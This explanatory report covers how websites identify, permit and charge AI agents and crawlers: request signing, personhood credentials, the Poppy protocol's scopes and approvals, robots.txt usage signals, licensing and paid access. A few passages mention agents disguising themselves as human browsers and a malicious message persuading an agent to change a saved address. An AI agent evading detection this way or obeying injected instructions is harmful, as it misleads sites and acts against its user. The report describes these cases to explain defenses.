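Meta appears to have started signing requests more recently. Jérôme Segura, head of threat research at the bot-detection company DataDome, noticed signatures on some requests from the Muse agent and the Meta-WebIndexer crawler, starting around October 12, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*). Meta had not announced the change. At the end of October, Segura still saw relatively few signed requests, and he gave no percentage. He did not mention Meta-ExternalAgent, which collects pages for AI training, but left open whether other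 Meta programs were signing.

Meta has a large effect on how much agent traffic is signed. Its Muse sends most of the AI agent requests that one security company sees (Southern, *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, 2026). If Meta still signs only a small share of them, much of the agent traffic that the security company sees is unsigned.

More companies are ready to check signatures than to sign all their agents' requests. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN Security and Vercel, which provide hosting or security for websites, check OpenAI's signatures automatically, and DataDome can check Meta's. Their customers only have to decide what to do with a verified agent.

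A site can also check signatures itself, as the ticket seller SeatGeek does for ChatGPT's agent. Its engineers found that small errors, such as including query parameters in a web address's path or adding a second pair of quotation marks, produced the wrong text to verify. They fixed these errors by running real ChatGPT requests through Cloudflare's code and comparing the results. Most site owners will probably leave this work to security providers, which gives those providers more influence over which agents sites allow.

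### Impersonation and unsigned agents

Signing makes it much harder to impersonate a known agent, especially when the operator signs every request. A scraper can copy Google-Agent's user-agent string, but it can't produce Google's signature without the private key. A site benefits from this only if it rejects unsigned requests that use Google-Agent's name. It can't safely do so while Google signs only some of its requests, because an unsigned one might be genuine.

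Signing doesn't help a site detect an agent that poses as a person, because an operator that wants to hide can leave its requests unsigned. The request that Willison published was labeled as coming from Chrome, and he recognized ChatGPT from the `Signature-Agent` header. Without the signature headers, the site would have had to rely on bot detection.

Sites can't solve this by rejecting unsigned requests, because people's ordinary browsers don't sign requests either. Meunier and Major therefore warn that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is automated, human or evading anything. Segura said that DataDome still needed to examine technical traits of the browser to detect Meta's agents reliably.

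Operators have some reason to sign their agents' requests. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) presents signing as a way for agents to face fewer CAPTCHAs and blocks. Signing has this benefit only if sites treat signed agents better than disguised ones.

Because sites may be unable to tell some agents from customers, Tom Loosemore of the consultancy Public Digital recommends checking signatures where they exist and also limiting what any visitor can do (Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*). He suggests spending caps, fresh confirmation of important actions, receipts and a way to undo mistakes. A retailer could ask the customer to confirm an expensive return without checking whether an agent had requested it. These measures would reduce the harm from a disguised agent in a customer's account, but wouldn't stop a scraper from copying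 public product pages.

### Anonymous and personhood credentials

If people had to sign their requests too, unsigned agents would stand out, but nobody could browse anonymously. Sites often don't need a visitor's name. Cloudflare points out that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", and that sites mostly need to know about a visitor's behavior and intent.

An anonymous credential proves that a visitor has a certain property without revealing who the visitor is. For example, a phone maker could confirm that a customer has a genuine device and give the customer's browser 100 single-use tokens a day. The phone maker uses a blind signature, which lets it sign the tokens without seeing their final form. A shop can check that a token is genuine, but even if the shop and the phone maker compared records, they couldn't tell from the token which customer had used it. The daily allowance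 limits how much one customer can do, and an agent could use the customer's tokens in the same way.

This privacy involves a tradeoff, which Cloudflare describes as a trilemma. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a system for limiting requests can have only two of three properties: decentralization, anonymity and accountability. Web Bot Auth gives up anonymity. Any operator can publish a key without asking permission, and sites can use its address to hold it responsible for what it does. Anonymous tokens can let sites limit visitors without identifying them, but sites have to trust the issuers, who decide which people and devices qualify.

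A personhood credential is an anonymous credential showing that its holder is a real person who has only one credential from that issuer. It would make it harder for one operator to pose as thousands of separate customers. The issuer has to check that each applicant is real and new, which may require identity documents, biometric data such as an iris scan, or a meeting in person. These checks collect sensitive information and can exclude people who lack documents or refuse to be scanned. Having several issuers would reduce dependence on any one of them, but a person could then get a credential from each.

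Sites also need a way to ban someone whose name they don't know. A credential can give its holder a different fixed pseudonym on each site, so that a ban lasts but two sites can't link their records of the same person. This makes the holder less anonymous, because each site can link all of that person's visits to it.

Either kind of credential would need support from browsers and sites to become common. Google, Shopify and several browser makers are backing PACT, a protocol that Cloudflare is developing (Montti (2026), in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*). PACT is meant to verify legitimate access by both humans and AI agents (Collins (2026), in *Keeping the internet authentic*).

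Even a perfect personhood credential wouldn't prove that a person was using the site. People could lend or sell their credentials, or give them to their agents. The retailer might not mind, because it could still limit returns per person. Yelp, which wants payment for non-human traffic, still couldn't tell whether a person or an agent was asking to join the waitlist.

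## Limited permission to act for a user

A retailer needs to know both which company runs an agent and what the customer has allowed it to do. Often the customer can't set any limits. According to the Personal Agent Protocol website, a company currently either blocks the agent or lets it sign in as the user, with all of the user's powers. The protocol's developers argue that companies waste effort detecting agents, which in turn waste effort avoiding detection, and they don't expect this to last.

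The Personal Agent Protocol (Poppy), an open standard that Sierra and Meta announced on October 6, 2026, is meant to create options between these extremes. Sierra announced version 1.0 on November 13. A hotel that adopts Poppy could let any agent search for rooms, but show reservations only after the user signs in and require the user's approval for a booking. Schwab's MCP server, which doesn't let an AI model move money, is already a compromise of this kind. Poppy is intended to let an agent find and use such arrangements in the same way at every company.

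### Finding the retailer and starting as a guest

The Poppy website illustrates the protocol with a jacket return too, at a fictional shop. If shop.example supported Poppy, the agent would start by requesting a file at a fixed address, `https://shop.example/.well-known/poppy.json`. The file identifies the company and lists its APIs and the address of its own customer-service agent, if it has one. It also lists scopes, which are named permissions that an agent can request. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, reproduces an example from the 1.0 specification. A shorter file on the same pattern might look like this:

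```json
{
  "protocol_version": "1.0",
  "organization": { "name": "Jacket Shop", "domain": "shop.example" },
  "auth": {
    "scopes": {
      "orders:read": "See your past orders and returns",
      "orders:write": "Return or exchange items",
      "addresses": "See and change your saved addresses"
    },
    "scope_hints": {
      "orders:read": { "changes": "none" },
      "orders:write": { "changes": "irreversible" }
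    }
  }
}
```

The hints indicate that an agent with `orders:write` can make irreversible changes. The specification's example also marks scopes that expose personal data and describes when an agent needs each one. For instance, an agent doesn't need access to saved addresses just to enter an address at checkout. A user who reads this has a reason to refuse an agent that asks for more access than it needs.

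The session and sign-in steps below follow draft 0.1, which Sierra published on October 9. Version 1.0 may differ in some details. The agent starts a guest session, in which nobody has signed in. It can check whether the shop has a larger jacket in stock and ask about the returns policy.

The shop can already tell which agent it is dealing with. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes a developer kit for the draft from Charles's company, Datalayer. An agent built with the kit signs statements about itself with its own keys, which serves a similar purpose to Web Bot Auth. It also gives each company a different identifier for the same user, so a shop can recognize a returning user but can't use the identifier to match its records with another shop's.

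### Signing in and choosing scopes

The agent needs access to the customer's account to see the order. Poppy uses OAuth, a common standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

The agent first checks that the shop and the sign-in server belong together. The shop's `poppy.json` file lists the server, and the server's file must list shop.example. Without the second check, a fraudulent shop could list a real shop's sign-in server. The user would see a genuine sign-in page, and the agent might then use the resulting access at the fraudulent shop.

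The user then signs in on the retailer's own page and chooses which access to grant. The agent receives tokens, pieces of data that it sends with its requests to show what it may do. Suppose the user grants `orders:read` and `orders:write` but not `addresses`. If a malicious message later persuades the agent to change the delivery address saved in the account, the retailer's server can refuse because the token doesn't include `addresses`. The server can do this even if the AI model doesn't notice the trick, whereas an agent with the user's password could have made the change.

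But scopes are only as narrow as the company makes them. In the example, `orders:write` covers every order in the account, so an agent that returned the scarf instead of the jacket would still be acting within its permission. A user also can't let the agent see saved addresses without letting it change them, because one scope covers both.

Users may not choose permissions carefully, either. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, predicts that most customers will accept the recommended defaults, so that "the default effectively becomes the standard". He gives no data, but this is plausible for someone who just wants to return a jacket. If the sign-in page preselects every scope, many agents will probably have more access than they need.

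Draft 0.1 gives the agent two kinds of access. A short-lived session token covers calls to the company's APIs and conversations with the company's own agent. Signing in also gives the user's agent lasting access to the account, so the user doesn't have to sign in again for every task. This is convenient for a user whose agent tracks deliveries every week, but a single decision to sign in can have effects months later.

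For most requests in Charles's kit, the agent must send the token and also prove each time that it holds a particular private key, using an OAuth extension called DPoP. Somebody who copies only the token therefore can't use it. The exception is requests to a company's MCP server, where anyone who has the token can use it, but only at that server's address.

The company can also allow the agent to sign in for the user with an email address and password. Charles's kit calls this Mediated Sign-In and keeps the password away from the AI model. The banks' objection to shared credentials still applies, because a password stored with the agent would open the whole account on the ordinary website, even if the token the agent receives is limited. A bank can refuse this method and require sign-in on its own page, or permit fewer scopes when an agent uses it.

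### Approving the return

Once it has access, the agent can make the return by calling an API function, talking to the retailer's own agent or using the web pages, depending on what the retailer offers. All of these belong to one session, so the retailer can connect the question about the returns policy with the return itself.

The web pages need the most care. The agent's browser proves which session it belongs to, and the site sets a cookie (a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests) so that the site can apply the user's permissions on each page. But a retailer may have built its pages to let anyone who has signed in do everything. If the developers add a permission check to the returns page but forget the address page, the agent can still do things on the address page that the user refused to allow.

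Scopes can't show that the user wants this particular return, so the user may have to approve it separately. Charles's kit handles this with its Operations extension. The retailer proposes an "operation", such as returning the jacket for a refund of $80 to the original card, and the agent shows it to the user. The user approves that exact version, the agent confirms it, and the retailer carries it out at most once, so the agent can try again after a failed connection without causing a second refund. If the retailer deducts a $6 shipping fee after the user's approval, the proposal has changed and needs new approval.

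A user who doesn't want to approve every action can grant a standing permission with limits on each of its terms. For example, the user might allow the agent, until the end of the month, to return any item that costs less than $50. This saves time, but a mistake within those limits could go unnoticed until the user checks the account.

Charles reports that every combination of Python and TypeScript software for the agent and the company passed all 91 of the kit's conformance tests. This is good evidence that developers can build the system the draft describes. But Datalayer wrote the software for both sides, so the tests don't show whether developers working independently would interpret the draft the same way.

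### Revoking access

The user or the company can revoke the agent's lasting access, and Charles's kit also lets the user narrow it. A customer could remove `orders:write` after the return and keep `orders:read` so that the agent can track the refund. If the customer had shared a password instead, they would have to change it to end the agent's access, and that could also lock out other programs that use it.

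Revocation may not take effect immediately. The session token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed record that a server can check without contacting the sign-in server. A server that relies only on this check will accept a revoked token until it expires, which is one reason to keep the token's lifetime short. Revocation also does not reverse a return the agent has already made or delete order details its operator has copied.

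### What changed between draft 0.1 and version 1.0

Poppy went through four drafts in a month, according to Lane's *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (2026). Sierra's design partners, the companies that help shape the protocol, tested the drafts on real websites, APIs and agents for five weeks, and version 1.0 includes corrections from those tests.

The change in scopes matters most to users. In October, poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, described draft 0.1 as offering either read-only or write access, with finer permissions left for later. The 1.0 example separates orders from saved addresses and from signed-in use of the website. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Charles's kit for draft 0.1 already used separate order scopes in its sample shop. Still, a user who granted the October draft's general write permission would have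 had to trust the agent with more of the account.

Version 1.0 also makes it easier for a company to start with basic features and add others later. Companies can give agents more guidance and receive more feedback from them. An industry can add functions through extensions without changing the core protocol, and Shopify helped write an extension for commerce.

### Adoption in November 2026

Sierra's claims, relayed by PyTorchKR, suggest that Poppy was already very widely adopted when it was about five weeks old. Sierra says that every Shopify store now publishes a Poppy file automatically, and that Poppy is active for all users of Meta's Muse, which checks for it first on every site it visits. Because Muse generates so much agent traffic, this could bring many agents to the new interface. Shopify merchants don't have to do anything to publish the file, so its presence is little evidence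 that a store's owner has thought about agents.

PyTorchKR checked the files of three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury on November 17. All four were written for draft 0.4, which is incompatible with version 1.0, so an agent that supports only the new version couldn't use them. Four files are a small sample, Muse may support both versions, and Shopify can presumably update its stores centrally. Still, a count of published files can overstate how many companies a given agent can deal with.

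Sierra named three companies as putting Poppy into use, and they are at different stages:

- Mercury lets customers' agents check balances, review transactions and organize receipts. Agents can also request transfers, which Mercury sends only after the request passes the account's approval policy.
- Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and flight status, and find a booking from its reference number and the passenger's surname. Members of its loyalty program can have an agent look for a business-class upgrade, which the member approves before payment. The airline is still developing a way to complete purchases without leaving the conversation.
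- Synchrony, a consumer finance company, is only exploring how agents could help customers find products that suit their budget and its financing, according to Sierra's own description.

Mercury is the most informative case because it lets agents request transfers, the action that most worried JPMorgan's finance chief, but adds its own approval policy instead of relying on the agent's judgment. Sierra has not published the number of transfers or errors, so it is too early to say how well this works.

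By the release of version 1.0, Poppy had more than 100 design partners, including OpenAI and Visa. A design partner hasn't necessarily opened its site to agents. Anthropic, Google and Amazon were not in the partner announcements checked for poppy.md on October 11.

Several other protocols overlap with Poppy. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) calls one run by Visa a rival, and Stripe and Shopify had already joined it. But according to poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol proves an agent's identity, while Poppy covers whether and how far the customer has allowed the agent to act. A shop could therefore use both.

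A closer competitor is the Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol from the companies Decagon and Instinct, which launched on the same day and also deals with the customer's consent. It shares the initials PACT with Cloudflare's protocol for anonymous credentials but is a different project. Instinct was a launch partner of Poppy, and Decagon joined Poppy's working group, so the two protocols could still merge.

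### Permissions without signing in

Much of what agents do on websites doesn't involve an account. For these cases, Marro, Chan and colleagues proposed a simpler file in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (January 2026). A site publishes `agent-permissions.json`, which lists how agents may interact with its pages and can direct them to an API. A shop might let agents search its catalog but tell them not to post reviews. The file builds on the idea of robots.txt, which covers the pages a program may visit, by also covering what the program may do there.

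This is much easier to adopt than Poppy's sign-in system, because the site's owner only has to write a file. But the file doesn't enforce its rules. The rules are the same for a customer's agent as for a stranger's, and the file can't show that a user has agreed to anything. Marro and colleagues hope that sites will focus on blocking agents that break the rules instead of all agents. To do that, a site has to detect violations, and an agent disguised as a person can break these rules as easily as it can ignore robots.txt.

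The retailer could use both files: `agent-permissions.json` to tell visiting agents not to add items to the basket faster than a person would, and Poppy to control access to the customer's orders.

### Authenticated delegation

Poppy records the user's permission separately with each company. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (January 2025), South, Marro and colleagues proposed a record that the user signs and the agent can present. Their proposal extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard that lets one service confirm a user's identity to another.

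Their system has three tokens. One identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and can describe its properties. The third, a delegation token, links the other two and specifies what the agent may do and for how long. The user signs the delegation token, so the retailer can check that this customer gave this agent permission to return items until Friday. If somebody later disputes the return, the token is also evidence of who authorized what.

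That dispute shows most clearly how a delegation token differs from a scope in Poppy. After an OAuth sign-in, the retailer has its own record that the customer clicked "allow". A delegation token gives the customer, the agent's operator and the retailer the same signed statement. The token's value depends on who controls the signing key. If the agent can use the key without asking the customer, a valid signature doesn't show that the customer saw the request.

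Most people would rather set an agent's limits by writing "only return clothes that I bought this month" than by choosing from a list of scopes. An AI model could follow that sentence directly, but it might misread it or obey a contrary instruction from a web page. South and colleagues therefore propose translating such sentences into structured rules that software can enforce. The translation can still be wrong, but a user can review a rule before the agent starts work, which is harder to do with a model's later decisions.

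### Rules that a site can enforce

Permission works best when the site can check it on its own server. The site has little control over what the agent does elsewhere.

| Rule | What the site can do | What depends on the agent or its operator |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may see orders but not change them | Refuse any change without the right scope | Very little, if the site checks every route |
| The user must approve each return | Carry out only the version it proposed, and only once | Showing the user the correct details and reporting the answer truthfully |
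| Access ends when the user revokes it | Reject the agent's tokens | Deleting data that the operator has already copied |
| An AI must say that it is an AI in a conversation | Look for signs of automation | Answering truthfully |
| Agents must not post reviews (`agent-permissions.json`) | Block agents that it catches | Reading the file and following it |
| The agent must use Poppy instead of the user's password | Block automated logins that it recognizes | Looking for the Poppy file and using it |

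An agent that already has the user's password can bypass Poppy and its rules by signing in through the ordinary page. Its operator is more likely to choose Poppy if the interface covers the user's task and the ordinary route is unreliable. If a retailer offers `orders:read` but no way to make a return through Poppy, the operator still has a reason to use the password.

User approval is the weakest point in the protocol itself. According to PyTorchKR, signed approvals are not in Poppy 1.0 but are planned for a later version. When the agent reports the user's decision, the retailer can check that the confirmed refund is the one it proposed, but not that the user saw it. Until signed approvals are available, the retailer can ask the customer to confirm on the retailer's own page or app. This is slower, and it only helps if the agent can't press the confirmation button itself.

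Payments tied to approvals are also not yet available. This matters little for the refund, but it would matter if the customer instead exchanged the jacket for one that costs $40 more. A payment tied to the approval could be limited to that shop and that amount, while an agent with the customer's card number could use it at other shops and for other amounts.

Push notifications, another planned feature, would let the retailer tell the agent when the refund has gone through. Without them, the agent has to check repeatedly to report the refund promptly, and each check adds to the site's automated traffic.

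Even with these additions, a scope would control only which data the agent can fetch, not whether its operator sells the data or trains a model on it. To restrict those uses, the retailer has to set terms that the operator accepts and find a way to enforce them.

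## Terms of use and prices that machines can read

Suppose shop.example also publishes a guide to choosing a winter jacket. The shop wants search engines to list the guide and customers' agents to read it, but it doesn't want AI companies to train models on it. It can't state this directly in robots.txt, because its rules cover which pages a crawler may fetch, not how the crawler's operator uses them.

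Many site owners get around this by naming crawlers one at a time, since the large AI companies run separate crawlers for training and for search. About 13% of 668,523 websites did this in September 2026, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent* covers 70 large publishers, of which 39 completely blocked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, but only 16 completely blocked its search crawler. Owners have to update their lists whenever a new crawler appears, and they can't list a crawler they have never heard of.

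### The IETF's categories of use

The IETF's AI Preferences working group wants to replace these lists with a shared set of terms. In the September draft, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three uses that a site can allow, disallow or leave open:

- AI training (`train-ai`): using content to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model.
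- AI use (`ai-use`): giving content to a generative model as input, when the user did not provide it directly.
- Search (`search`): using content in an application whose main purpose is to select pages and send people to them.

A companion draft by Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, covers where to put these preferences. The shop could add a line to robots.txt:

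```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, ai-use=y, search=y
```

The `Allow` line tells crawlers which pages they may fetch, and the `Content-Usage` line gives preferences for how the fetched content is used. *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* (日高, 2026) quotes the rule that usage preferences apply only to pages that crawlers may fetch.

The search category covers only results that link to the original page, and it excludes summaries. An AI-written summary of the jacket guide therefore counts as AI use, even if it appears in a search engine. Search also takes priority over the other two categories. If the shop refuses training but allows search, a search company may still train models on the guide, provided it uses them only to produce search results that meet this definition.

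An agent that finds the guide and reads it for a customer probably falls under AI use. This is less clear if the customer gives the agent the guide's address, because the working group has not decided whether that counts as providing the page directly. If it does, a site that disallows AI use would refuse agents that find the page themselves, but not agents that customers send there. None of the three categories covers actions. Returning a jacket isn't a use of the site's content, so the shop would need something like Poppy to set rules for returns.

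Keller and Thomson state that recipients choose whether to follow these preferences, which are not a security mechanism. If two statements about the same page conflict, the more restrictive one applies, but a contract can override both. The shop could therefore publish a refusal of training and still sell one company permission privately.

The drafts don't yet represent a consensus of the working group, and Lumar, which sells tools for analyzing websites, knows of no deployments beyond the authors' own demonstrations. Cloudflare's Content Signals, introduced in September 2025, are in wider use. They cover training, AI input and search much as the drafts do. Jesus and Morrison found them on 4% of the sites in Cloudflare's scan, while 78% had a robots.txt file.

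Cloudflare's label for training is `ai-train`, while the IETF's is `train-ai`. Software that follows the IETF draft has to ignore labels it doesn't know, so a site owner who mixes them up expresses no preference. Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) warns that the lack of a shared vocabulary is becoming a structural risk as opt-outs and licensing signals multiply. Photographs need another method, because preferences stated in a file on the original site don't accompany copies elsewhere. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* describes labels that photographers can put inside the image file, so that the labels stay with copies.

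### The training opt-out backed by four AI companies

On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support for a simpler signal that covers only training. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the proposal and said that his company had started to implement it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces its example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
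Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

No crawler uses the name in this rule, which asks every participating company not to train on the site's pages, except those in the press kit. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* adds no new syntax to robots.txt, so many existing crawlers can read the signal with little change. The signal doesn't stop crawlers from fetching the pages. Under this proposal, a general `Disallow` rule for all crawlers expresses no preference about training, so a site can't opt out by accident.

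Microsoft will honor the signal from February 1, 2027, and Google intends to do so early that year. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises to honor it "in the coming months" and keeps its existing controls for individual crawlers. Meta has made no commitment.

They will also apply it differently. Google will use the same signal to keep a site's pages out of Gemini answers that draw on the web, unless the site already has a rule for Google-Extended, Google's older opt-out. Microsoft offers a separate preference for grounding, in which an AI system retrieves current information to answer a question, but warns that refusing it could make a publisher less visible in AI products. Publishers can therefore refuse training and still appear in AI answers more easily at Microsoft than at Google.

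The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks it could become the usual method anyway because the companies behind it are so large. She finds the lack of a matching signal for search notable, given that Google and Microsoft control almost the entire web search market. She also points out that the industry has shifted its attention from training to what models do with content afterwards.

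Alex Springer of the publisher coalition SPUR also objects that the draft, as he reads it, treats training as permitted unless a site opts out. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with online publishers, called the signal "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to stop buying material from outside scrapers or using collections such as Common Crawl (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). He still sees some value in having one more control. His objection is more serious than Springer's for a site that has already opted out, because a company could honor the signal with its own crawler and still train on a copy of the jacket guide that somebody else collected.

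### Really Simple Licensing

A publisher that would accept training for a fee can't express that condition with a "yes" or "no". Really Simple Licensing (RSL), an open standard launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit, Yahoo and other publishers, lets a site set conditions in a license file and add the file's address to robots.txt. The file lists permitted uses and the terms for them, such as a credit, a subscription, or a payment for each crawl or each time a model uses the content in an answer.

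Payment per answer is closest to what publishers want, because a single copy of a popular article might help answer a million questions. But the answers appear on the AI company's service, where publishers can't count them, so they have to rely on the company's reports or negotiate a right to audit them.

| Signal | What a site can state | Does it cover training? | Does it cover an agent reading for a user? |
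|---|---|---|---|
| IETF vocabulary (draft) | Allow or disallow each use | Yes | Usually; undecided if the user supplies the address |
| Content Signals | Allow or disallow each use | Yes | Yes, as AI input |
| Shared training opt-out | Allow or disallow training, by path | Yes | No, though Google extends it to Gemini grounding |
| RSL | Permitted uses, with prices or other conditions | Yes | Yes, if the license includes AI input |

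### One paid request

RSL can state a price without collecting it, whereas Cloudflare's pay per crawl, introduced as a private test in July 2025, does both. It uses the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which has existed since 1997 but which few sites have used.

Suppose a crawler requests the jacket guide and the shop charges one cent per page. Cloudflare, which handles requests for the shop, replies with the price instead of the page:

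```http
HTTP/1.1 402 Payment Required
crawler-price: USD 0.01
```

If the operator has set its crawler to accept this price, the crawler repeats the request:

```http
GET /guides/winter-jackets HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01
```

Cloudflare then sends the page with status 200, the normal code for success, and a header that confirms the charge. It later bills the operator and passes the money to the shop. The crawler can also include a maximum price in its first request. If the shop's price is no higher, Cloudflare sends the page immediately.

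The payment standard x402 uses the same status code but doesn't need a shared billing account. The site replies with machine-readable payment terms, and the agent pays and repeats its request. Agents typically pay in stablecoins, crypto tokens with a value tied to the dollar, so an agent with a funded wallet can buy a page from a site its operator has never dealt with. Somebody still has to decide how much the agent may spend and on what. Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase set up a foundation to promote x402.

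*AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports 13 million payments by agents on the XRP Ledger, the payment network associated with the company Ripple. This total counts transactions, so it doesn't show how many of them bought web pages or how much any publisher earned. Cloudflare's agent readiness scan checks for x402 support but doesn't count it towards the score yet.

### Why a price needs identification and blocking

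A crawler's operator can avoid paying the shop a cent for the jacket guide by disguising the crawler as Chrome, but disguise has its own costs, such as renting network addresses, repeating failed requests and risking a lawsuit. If these add up to a fifth of a cent per page, an operator that cares only about money won't pay the shop more than that. Better blocking makes disguise more expensive, so the shop can charge more. An operator also won't pay the shop for a guide that it can copy from a less protected site.

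The shop wants people to read the guide for free and Google to list it, so it can't block everyone. It has to separate programs from people, and programs that should pay from those that shouldn't. Pay per crawl does this with signed requests, using the same method as Web Bot Auth. The signature lets Cloudflare charge the right operator and stops a scraper from spending another company's money. RSL has an optional equivalent, in which a crawler gets a license token and sends it with its requests.

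With x402, the shop may not need to know who is buying a page if the payment is valid. That is enough for selling the jacket guide, but not for giving access to the customer's account. Daodu points out that a site receiving a payment can't tell which user the agent represents or whether that user approved the purchase. The identity company Proof has proposed a protocol for this called x401, which would let a site demand an identity checked against a government document and a biometric signature. Such a check seems excessive for a one-cent page but might be reasonable for a bank transfer.

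Paying for a page also doesn't determine what the buyer may do with it. Unless the shop attaches a license, an operator that buys the guide to answer one question might keep it for training.

### Why flat prices suit crawlers better than users' agents

In Cloudflare's first design for pay per crawl, a site charged the same price for every page. This is workable for the operator of a training crawler. At one cent each, a million pages cost $10,000, and the operator can decide in advance whether the whole collection is worth that. Some pages will be useless and others worth far more than a cent, but the operator only has to judge the average value of a page correctly. It also needs only one account and one budget for all the purchases.

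An agent that needs a single page can't rely on this average. It can't judge the page before paying, and it may have to open several to find the right one. The agent that opened forty pages to compare jackets would owe 40 cents, while some WebMCP agents spent half a cent on computing for a whole task. Approving each one-cent charge would take the user more effort than the cent is worth, so the user has to set a budget and trust the agent to spend it sensibly.

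A flat price is often wrong for the site too. The shop has little reason to charge even a cent for its returns policy, or for a product page that might lead to an $80 sale. A newspaper's articles differ in value to readers, who might pay a dollar for one investigation but nothing for yesterday's weather. x402 lets sites set a different price for each page, but somebody has to choose those prices. When a customer already has an account, giving their agent permission to use it is usually more suitable than charging per page.

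### Negotiated licenses and paid feeds

Large buyers and sellers can agree on terms directly. Yelp's data licensing program, for example, uses licenses that also determine who gets access. A contract can cover what happens after the data leaves the site, including whether the buyer may train on the data, how long the buyer may keep it and how the buyer must credit the source. If the buyer breaks the contract, the seller can sue a known company. A robots.txt signal or a one-cent payment gives the seller less protection.

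The drawback is the cost of negotiating. FT Strategies found 30 commercial relationships involving AI or AI search in its data on large publishers, which have lawyers and sales staff to arrange them. A start-up with a few thousand users may not be able to afford a similar deal, or even get a reply. Its users then lose access too, even if they would pay for a single request.

A paid feed is a more standardized product, in which the seller provides its data in bulk, in a consistent format and with regular updates, as Wikimedia does for large users of Wikipedia. Buyers get fresh data without running a crawler, and the seller's ordinary pages get less traffic. This suits a company that needs millions of restaurant listings every day, but not an agent booking one table for a user.

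### Whether small sites gain anything

Prices may earn small sites very little. A hobby site that gets 20,000 requests a month from AI crawlers and charges one cent for each would earn $200 if operators paid for every request, but only $2 if they paid for one in a hundred and skipped the rest. Most operators could skip the site without much loss, because one small site rarely has a noticeable effect on a model trained on billions of pages. The owner might also lose readers by disappearing from AI answers, the risk Microsoft warns about.

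Supporters of RSL reply that small sites don't have to bargain alone. The RSL Collective, a nonprofit, aims to negotiate for many publishers together, much as music rights organizations collect fees from radio stations for songwriters. An AI company can ignore one blog more easily than a million sites that offer a single license. A small site can also use Cloudflare's blocking to help enforce its terms without employing a security team.

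Collective bargaining solves the problem of negotiating costs, but it doesn't make each site's share large. Songwriters with few listeners earn little from their collecting societies, and a site with few readers should expect the same. Sites with information that is hard to find elsewhere, such as a repair forum for one brand of tractor, will probably be exceptions. Most other small sites are more likely to benefit from a lower hosting bill, because a crawler that refuses to pay gets a short reply instead of the full page.

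## Whether official access reduces covert scraping

Dedicated interfaces can reduce covert scraping only if official access serves an agent's operator better than scraping does, and sometimes it doesn't. Several large sites have had official channels for programs for years, but scrapers still copy their pages.

### A model of the operator's choice

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. An operator uses the official channel when:

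official value − price − integration cost > covert value − covert cost − expected penalty

The integration effort is the work needed to connect the operator's software to the channel. The expected penalty is the probability of detection multiplied by the harm detection would do to the operator, such as a lawsuit or a wider block.

Suppose shop.example sells a feed of its product data. The feed is worth 10 to one operator and costs 0.5 to integrate. Scraping the same products is worth only 8, because the scraper misses some pages and gets others late. Disguising the scraper costs 2 and the expected penalty is 1, so covert access is worth 5 overall. Official access is worth 9.5 minus the price, so the operator prefers the feed at any price below 4.5 and switches to covert access above that.

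That limit moves if the other numbers change:

| Situation | Official access, before the price | Covert access | Highest price the operator would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 9.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Better blocking raises the covert cost from 2 to 4 | 9.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| The operator already has a scraper that works on most sites, so the covert cost falls to 0.5 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 3 |
| The feed leaves out half of what the operator wants, so its value falls to 5 | 4.5 | 5 | None, even if the feed is free |

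A new law could have the same effect as better blocking. More than 300 publishing executives planned to press Congress in September 2026 for a bill against scraping without permission (Guaglione, 2026, *Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal ‘bad bots’*). If such a law raised the expected penalty from 1 to 3, the shop could charge up to 6.5.

Operators can also buy covert access from vendors. Digiday's *New data shows publishers face growing AI bot, third-party scraper activity* describes a report by Goldstein that identified 21 vendors of scraped content, in what he calls a $1 billion industry. Publishers earn nothing from these sales. Goldstein argues that the vendors' customers have shown they are willing to pay, so publishers only need to organize a licensed supply. The model partly supports this. A customer that pays a vendor 2 for scraped pages might pay the publisher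 more for a better product, but the vendor's low price limits how much more.

The model also leaves out two important complications. An operator can use the official feed for most of a site and scrape the rest. A large company also may not make a single decision, because several of its teams may collect the same data separately, as Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, has noted.

### Wikimedia's free downloads

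Wikimedia is a useful case because much of its official access is free. Anyone can download dumps (files containing the text of a whole wiki) or request individual pages through an API. Companies that need large volumes can pay for a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. The operator in the model would readily choose official access when it is free.

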